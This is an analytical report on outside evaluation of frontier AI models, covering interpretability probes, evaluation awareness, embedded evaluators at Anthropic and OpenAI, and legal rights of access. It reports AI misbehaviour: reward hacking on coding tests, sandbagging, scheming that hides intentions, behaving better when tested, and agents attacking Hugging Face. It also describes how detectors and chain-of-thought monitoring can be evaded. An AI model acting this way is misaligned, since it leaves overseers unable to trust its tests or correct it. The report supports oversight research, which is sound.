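The team had good reason to doubt the probes, because it could not be sure they had learned to detect deception rather than something that merely accompanied it in the training examples. Harmless habits triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Taylor and colleagues later worked out that Maple's scores had looked high because the team had compared them with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. One of the probes failed the team's own check on Oak, and the team rightly discarded it. Nothing distinguished the correct reading from the wrong ones, and it changed nobody's mind.

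Sheshadri and colleagues describe a related problem, the "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can turn up the right clue without the investigating agent reaching the right conclusion. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can label, picked out components related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent had this clue but asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Pushing the models' activations towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those.

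White-box clues can still be valuable when the evaluator follows them up. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI but not of other regulation, and with chat alone the agent noticed this in 1 run out of 16. With the sparse autoencoder, which brought up components related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed in its answers, so a reader wouldn't have to trust the autoencoder at all. (The best prompting tools managed 15.)

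After key AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (24 September 2026), which discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, the blue team's inference in the sandbagging game looks weak. The team measured how much scores moved under different prompts and inferred an intention to underperform, but the harmless models' scores moved about as much.

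The sandbagging game supports the Brookings title, since the blue team already had the models' weights and activations when it picked the wrong model to release. But the game also shows that the title is incomplete, because even a more careful team could not have obtained the fine-tuning evidence in the first phase, when the rules forbade training.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for white-box access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing. Their argument is based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. The model may also recognise the test without mentioning it in its chain of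 thought. Apollo and AVERI therefore argue that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and distorts every black-box result, and that correcting for it requires access to activations.

Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Both results link reasoning about evaluation to fewer covert actions, which makes it less likely that the editing itself caused the changes. In the first comparison, a tester who left the reasoning alone would have understated the rate by 45 per cent.

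That is a large distortion, and it shows that awareness can change behaviour. But the experiment edited text, not activations, so it supports giving evaluators the raw chain of thought and the ability to alter it, which is grey-box access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the chain of thought. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. If that happened, evaluators would lose their best tool and would need activations much more than they do now.

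The argument for giving evaluators access to activations themselves depends on models having awareness that they never put into words. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8 per cent. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time using a newer method that translates activations into sentences.

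These numbers are difficult to check because when a detector flags a thought that the model never wrote down, there is usually no independent record of whether the model had it. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches every case in which the model is aware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those in which it is unaware. If the true rate of awareness were 1.6 per cent, the detector would flag about 6.5 per cent of all cases (0.016 + 0.05 × 0.984 ≈ 0.065). Anthropic's detector may be far more accurate, but the probes in the sandbagging game produced false alarms in ways their users could see but couldn't correct.

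Evaluators can also change a model's activations directly. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is more persuasive than a detector's reading because it measures what the model does. But pushing models towards honesty in *AuditBench* produced false confessions, so this method needs a control to test whether an equally strong push in an unrelated direction also makes the model behave worse.

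Apollo adds that training suppresses a signal in a model's activations less easily than one in its outputs. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but earlier research has shown that developers can train a model so that white-box detectors fail. The rules of the sandbagging game forbade the red team to do this, so the probes' partial success against Cedar came under favourable conditions.

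Current interpretability methods can't establish that a model is safe, but they can undermine false reassurance. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it misbehave, and a control rules out side effects, an evaluator has good reason to distrust its clean test results. The evaluator learns much less if suppression changes nothing, because the method may have suppressed the wrong thing.

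Fine-tuning doesn't fill this gap, because it may change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. One worked example is unlikely to teach a model much virology, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability. But one example of honest conduct may make the model more honest. Evaluators therefore need white-box access most when testing how a model is inclined to behave, which is also where white-box methods are least proven. Apollo is right that black-box tests can't settle such questions. Its call for access to activations is best understood as a bet that white-box methods will improve, and they will improve faster if outside evaluators can practise on frontier models.

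### How much is enough, and who decides

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that access should fit the purpose of each assessment. An outsider who checks the developer's own tests may need the documentation and a nearly identical model to rerun them on. One who brings independent tests needs more hands-on use and might benefit from a version with limited safety training. Someone trying to break the safeguards should have a model with representative safeguards. The Forum also says that evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should show that they can protect sensitive material before they get it.

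Much of this is sensible. An evaluator who wants to know whether a filter stops reworded requests gains little from gradients, and every extra form of access is something else to secure. A later section covers secure ways of giving white-box access. Deeper access also takes time to use. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, all far smaller than today's frontier systems, and still ran out of time. An outside evaluator with a week could easily spend all of it getting a probe to work.

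Often nobody knows the minimum access an evaluation needs until the work is done. After its first 160 hours, the blue team was confident in its judgement of Cedar, so neither the team nor a developer would have had an obvious reason to think it needed more access. The team found out that it had been wrong only after it trained the model.

Developers also have an interest in setting the minimum low. Casper and colleagues record that Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, said there would "always be better methods" for verifying a system than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. (Apollo has an interest too, since deeper access would make its own work more valuable.)

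Apollo's proposal for parity would address part of this problem. If a company's own evaluators used some form of access, outsiders should get an equivalent, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Access could still vary with the purpose of the evaluation, but the company would have to justify withholding a tool, whereas under the Forum's rule the evaluator has to justify asking for it. Parity seems the better default, because the company knows which tools its staff found useful and the evaluator often doesn't. But a company that never examines its own models' internals would not have to let outsiders examine them.

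The experiments also suggest that an evaluator with only a week should prioritize the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without safeguards, controls such as prefilling, and enough fine-tuning access to rerun each important test after training the model on a worked example. They suggest adding access to activations when the evaluator has more time and has already tested its detectors on models whose secrets it knows.

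Even the deepest access to a finished model doesn't let evaluators find every danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) lists three limits on testing the final checkpoint. One is evaluation awareness. Another is that some of the most severe harms may occur while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The third is that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, an evaluator can't learn from the weights whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

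## Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They examine the company as well as the model, and might look into whether a safety team had time to finish its tests, whether an executive overruled the results, or whether a filter was running everywhere it should have been. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off in its contractors' chats for 11 months, and testing the public product would not have revealed this.

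Companies also make claims about their own conduct. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assessors' task includes checking whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case. Testing the model can't show this, so assessors need the company's records and probably need to talk to the people involved.

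### What a finished model can hide

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final checkpoint, as outside evaluators often did until recently, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Training may also remove evidence of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want and conceals its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. A model partway through training may meet only one of those conditions, for example by scheming clumsily or by planning carefully in text that anyone can read. Evaluators who test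 intermediate checkpoints might catch it then. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely.

Evaluators can also check the training data to see whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, and review the decisions the developer made during training. Suppose a developer notices hostile reasoning in an early checkpoint, adds training examples with friendlier reasoning, and does the same each time the hostility returns. Each repair is sensible, but after ten of them the developer has in effect trained the model to write friendly reasoning regardless of how it then acts. The final checkpoint may look the same whether the repairs fixed the problem or hid it. An evaluator with a log of the ten repairs would at least know not to put much trust in the reasoning.

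Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this repair is too much, and that outsiders can't learn to interpret training runs until a company lets them try. Evaluators can do the work during training, so it need not delay a release.

This argument supports giving evaluators access to training, but they may not need to work inside the company to get it. Apollo itself suggests that a developer could start by running an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and sending back the transcripts. But an evaluator who relies on what the developer sends has to know what to ask for. Embedding is most useful for finding problems an evaluator wouldn't know to ask about, such as a failed test that nobody wrote up, because someone who sits near the training team may hear about it in passing. Embedded evaluators would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since they might have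 been looking at something else at the time.

### Five minimum conditions

By mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did staff of METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce, who would benefit from better terms.

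1. Evaluators should be independent. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Without these rules, an evaluator might soften a finding to protect its income.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Otherwise one group's blind spots go uncorrected, and a company can pick a single friendly evaluator.
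3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to reach the company's board without a filter. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This guards against bad news that never leaves the company, or that reaches the directors only after executives have toned it down.
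4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits and funding that will survive a harsh report. An evaluator who expects punishment may avoid awkward questions from the start.
5. Evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, along with candid one-on-one conversations with staff. There are exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. The danger here is that the company decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator mistakes a guided tour for an inspection.

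The first condition permits ordinary fees that don't depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract still has a reason to be lenient in the first, so the protected funding in the fourth condition matters. The fourth condition mentions lawsuits and funding but not the withdrawal of access. A company can withdraw access without going to court, and losing it hurts an embedded evaluator more than almost anything else. The signatories call the list incomplete and want such terms standardised and enforced, citing the AEF-1 standard as a start.

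### Two arrangements

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR staff had been working at the company since 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times.

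OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI assigns each one a subject and tailors the assessor's access to that subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
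| **Goodfire** | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, and safety case documents |

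Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has six people working for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, more than three times what METR spent on its first assessment at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

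The two arrangements compare as follows on the open letter's conditions.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | No payment, but free use of models | No payment to Transluce, but OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| **Several evaluators** | SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, which is in early talks with Hugging Face | Four, mostly on separate subjects |
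| **Transparency** | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo and Transluce publish, and OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| **Protection from retaliation** | Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December | Transluce can take disputes to executives and a board committee |
| **Access** | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Set for each assessment, with more at OpenAI's discretion |

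OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators, but the four organisations work on different subjects and will seldom check one another's conclusions. Apollo and METR overlap the most, because both look for misbehaviour that arose in training. METR also works inside both companies. That should help it notice when one has a safeguard the other lacks, but any blind spot METR has will affect both.

Each company retains some control over what the public learns. Anthropic has given up any veto over publication, and its terms limit redactions to narrow categories such as customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture (quoted in Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but Anthropic decides what falls within the categories. According to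 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from the embedding came out under looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms may have differed because the work began two months before the October announcement.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are a clear improvement on its old ones. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published contract excerpts that required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that, under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control and may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also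 report which access requests OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the risks from models that a company uses internally before any release were a main reason for embedding evaluators. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model, it can't publish that finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings, and Transluce can also take concerns to it directly. As with the White House Accord, everyone else has to trust the directors. Apollo plans to publish a report that covers internal deployment, so some information on the subject should still become public.

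### Altman's pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had vowed in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that it falls short of that pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as living up to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and also worrying, because OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger commitment. (The accord sets no level of access for outside evaluators, so it is easier to satisfy.)

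Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", even though it will see information that outside evaluators have generally not seen. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the service employees use to message one another.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot. Evaluators can still examine a narrow subject in depth, and METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Apollo's access to training data and to records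 of changes made during training is close to what it requested in July.

The open letter suggests judging Altman's promise by comparing an assessor's access with that of an employee doing the same job, which is a fair test. An OpenAI employee reviewing its alignment tests could presumably open a related test or read an old discussion of why a colleague had abandoned one. Transluce has to ask for anything outside the agreed material, and OpenAI may refuse. By this test, Mowshowitz is right that the pilot doesn't keep the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. It should then be clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is working towards it.

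Anthropic looks better in this comparison partly because much of the public account of METR's access comes from Anthropic itself, whereas Transluce and Apollo have described their own restrictions at OpenAI in some detail. An evaluator that reports its restrictions may still have more freedom than one that doesn't.

### Talking to the staff

Talking to employees is also a form of access. A file may show only that a model passed a test, while the engineer who ran the test may remember that the model passed on the third attempt, after someone changed the scoring. Employees can also tell an evaluator which file to open. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

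Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI's rules are tighter, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Von Arx read the terms as apparently allowing only two of the four assessors to talk to employees at all.

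Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a rumour in an evaluator's report would look like a finding. But OpenAI could also withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo has some protection against this, because it kept the right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and to explain how this limits its conclusions.

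The requirement to involve OpenAI is more troubling. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger may be willing to tell an evaluator privately, but not if the evaluator must inform the company first. Employees who have the most to report are probably especially unlikely to speak under this requirement.

The list of approved contacts has the merit that people on it know they may talk, but it does nothing for everyone else. Companies could give all their staff similar assurance with a written rule on what they may tell an embedded evaluator and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. Anthropic's encouragement is friendlier than OpenAI's list, but encouragement alone doesn't protect employees whose managers later object to what they said.

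### Independence and the bank examiner

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has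 since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models. They have a point, since someone who has never seen a large training run would struggle to find problems in one. But an evaluator can recruit people with that experience and still keep close friends and partners of the people under review off a particular assessment. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. In other industries, a cool-off period is a required wait before someone moves between a company and the body that checks it.

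METR's published work offers some evidence on whether these ties have made it timid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. This is only one disagreement, though, and METR accepted the company's main conclusion.

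Money is less of a problem than friendship in METR's case. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment and, according to Curi, says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for embedded evaluators. The METR team, for example, uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and free computing.

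Refusing payment also limits how many people an evaluator can send. Two and a half full-time staff can study one question about a company, but they can't watch all of its models and training runs. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture could supply far more people. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have customers and revenue to protect. The open letter's first condition rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, so Accenture would need to show that it has none with Anthropic. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also in question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's researchers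 are the main audience for the results.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. A bank examiner works for a public body that can demand records and order changes, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. In the United States, the agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money from compulsory fees, so a bank can't withhold funding because an examiner is strict. METR has no such authority, and had said long before that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. On 4 December Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's report, as White (2026) explains in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. A government supervisor would not have needed the company's permission to see it.

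The comparison also fails for AI evaluators in general, because they have few rules to check anything against, while bank examiners can check a bank's capital against a rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature when companies don't make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their judgements, so that others can use it to develop standards. METR does better on this than American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential.

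Evaluators without legal powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing findings that customers, investors and legislators can act on, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. That pressure depends on the evaluator being free to say that its access has shrunk or ended, and why. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access after a harsh report, the public would learn something from the withdrawal if METR could announce it, but might assume that the assessment had simply finished if a confidentiality agreement kept METR quiet.

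## Access as a right in contracts, codes and laws

An evaluator has a right of access only if the developer has a duty to provide it and faces some consequence for refusing. METR works inside Anthropic by permission, which a company can narrow or withdraw once any agreement with the evaluator runs out. Official language often obscures the difference between a right and permission. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, describes how its member companies implement third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

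Five questions help to tell a right from a permission:

1. Who holds it? If a company promises to admit "qualified experts", it can choose the experts, so no particular evaluator can insist on anything.
2. Who owes the access? A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it.
3. What must the developer provide? "Access" could mean the weights or a login to the public chatbot.
4. When must the developer provide it? Access that begins after release can't inform the decision to release.
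5. What happens if the developer refuses? If the answer is nothing, the evaluator has only a permission, however firm the wording.

A hypothetical clause might read, "The developer will give qualified experts appropriate access before release where feasible." This specifies who must provide access and roughly when, but not which experts are entitled to it, what they can access or what happens if the developer refuses. The words "where feasible" also weaken the whole commitment. A stronger clause would name the evaluator, require access to both the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, and prohibit release until the evaluator has had that access for 30 working days.

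The table applies the five questions to the main instruments, including one bill that hasn't passed. The firm rights all belong to governments.

| Instrument | Who holds the right | Who owes the access | What the developer must provide | When | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AEF-1**, a voluntary standard | An evaluator whose contract includes its terms | The developer that signed the contract | Sufficient access and resources | As the contract says | Whatever the contract provides |
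| **EU AI Act, Article 92** | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Providers of general-purpose models | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code | By the deadline in the Commission's request | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU code of practice**, before release | No particular evaluator | Companies that signed the code | "Appropriate" access for independent evaluators | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Nothing the evaluator can enforce |
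| **EU code of practice**, after release | Evaluators the company selects by published criteria | Companies that signed the code | The most capable released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | While the model is on the market | Nothing the evaluator can enforce |
| **California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act** | Nobody | Nobody | No access, only a public account of any part outside evaluators played | At release | Penalties for failing to report, not for refusing an evaluator |
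| **Warner's AI Safety Board bill**, not passed | A federal board | Frontier developers | Access to new models | At least 45 days before release | Enforcement by the government |

### A standard that evaluators adopted

AEF-1 is a set of terms for third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among its early adopters. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it meets the access term by testing model versions as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Such testing suits claims about the released product, but not claims about what someone could do with stolen weights.

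All three adopters are evaluators. Readers know what to expect of their work, but a developer owes them nothing until it signs a contract on the standard's terms. The standard could still strengthen their bargaining position if the best-known evaluators all turned down work on worse terms, because a developer that wanted to name a respected evaluator in its launch document would have to agree to better terms. But the developer could also hire an evaluator that hadn't adopted the standard.

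A contract can answer all five questions precisely, but suing is a poor remedy for missing access. Suppose a developer delivers a checkpoint two weeks late and releases the model on schedule. The evaluator can't finish its tests but loses very little money, so it may have little to claim in damages, and a judgment would arrive long after the release. A more useful remedy is a contractual right to announce what the developer withheld, such as the one Transluce has at OpenAI. But even a well-drafted contract expires, and the developer doesn't have to renew it.

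### What Europe can demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under it, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if it has received too little information to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

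The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and they would work under the Commission's right of access rather than their own. A developer that disliked an expert's last report therefore couldn't respond by ending the expert's access. That would remove one of the main pressures on an evaluator's independence.

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not activations, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards, so the Commission might have to argue that these count as appropriate means. Its procedure suits an investigation better than a routine test in the weeks before a launch. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn only part of what its experts find.

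The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers routine outside testing. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators.

Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks.

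Both exemptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need a month of outside testing and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one, using tests that no outsider has repeated. A developer might also report a shortage of evaluators when good ones were available but had rejected its terms.

The requirement for "appropriate" access is harder to enforce than the 20-day requirement, which anyone with the dates can check. An evaluator who got a helpful-only model but no fine-tuning access has no similarly clear test of whether that access was appropriate. If a company breaks its commitments, the evaluator can complain to the Commission but has no legal claim of its own.

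### Disclosure without access in California and New York

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both rely on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model that includes how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft federal Great American AI Act would set largely the same requirements for these reports.

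Evaluators can't use either law to obtain access, and a developer that gave them none could comply by stating that no third-party evaluators were involved. The disclosure rule is still useful because readers can compare companies, and in California a developer that exaggerates an evaluator's role risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

California nearly went further with an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

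State law could also help evaluators indirectly, by protecting employees who talk to them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, though not in the RAISE Act. California's protections cover reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. They would probably not help an engineer who confides in an embedded evaluator, which OpenAI's rules on approved contacts already make difficult.

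### Warner's two bills

Access remains voluntary under federal law. Under the executive order of June 2026, companies may offer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills that would make access compulsory.

Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), on the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, lists no co-sponsors. The bill would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. With the weights, the agency could fine-tune the model, read its activations and remove its safeguards without asking the company for anything more. None of the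 instruments in the table guarantees an evaluator that much access.

The 21 days are calendar days, or about 15 working days, fewer than the European code's 20. The duty also begins only when a company is about to put a model on the market, so it wouldn't cover a model that the company uses only internally.

The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Defining models by capability avoids a fixed threshold for computing power, which new training methods can make obsolete. But the government may not know whether a model qualifies until somebody has tested it, and the company will usually be the first to know. The bill would set up a board to develop these tests, and would let companies dispute whether they have to register a model.

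The proposed rule is weaker on enforcement than on access. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day a model was available in violation. Before suing, the attorney general would have to notify the company and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could therefore release a model without telling anyone, wait for the notice, and apparently escape the fine by withdrawing the model within the week. The expense and embarrassment of withdrawing a flagship product may be enough to deter a large company, but the fine alone probably wouldn't be. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, Europe's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $300 million. At the minimum of $100,000 a day, fines would take more than eight years to reach that sum.

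The bill's fine covers days on which the model is available without the company "having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA issues after testing. If a company handed its model over late, its fine could therefore keep growing until the agency issued that guidance.

The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the company could release the model without the government's approval and wouldn't have to fix anything the tests found. The NSA would offer guidance, which the company could ignore.

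Under the July bill, the NSA would open a secure test environment where qualified independent experts could pay a subsidised price to test frontier models before release. The government would decide who got in, as the Commission does under Article 92, so an evaluator wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The agency could restrict publication of the experts' findings to protect classified or proprietary information. If it interpreted "proprietary" broadly, the public might learn little from their work.

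Pressure for binding rules grew over the summer. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a second bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop.

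The new bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

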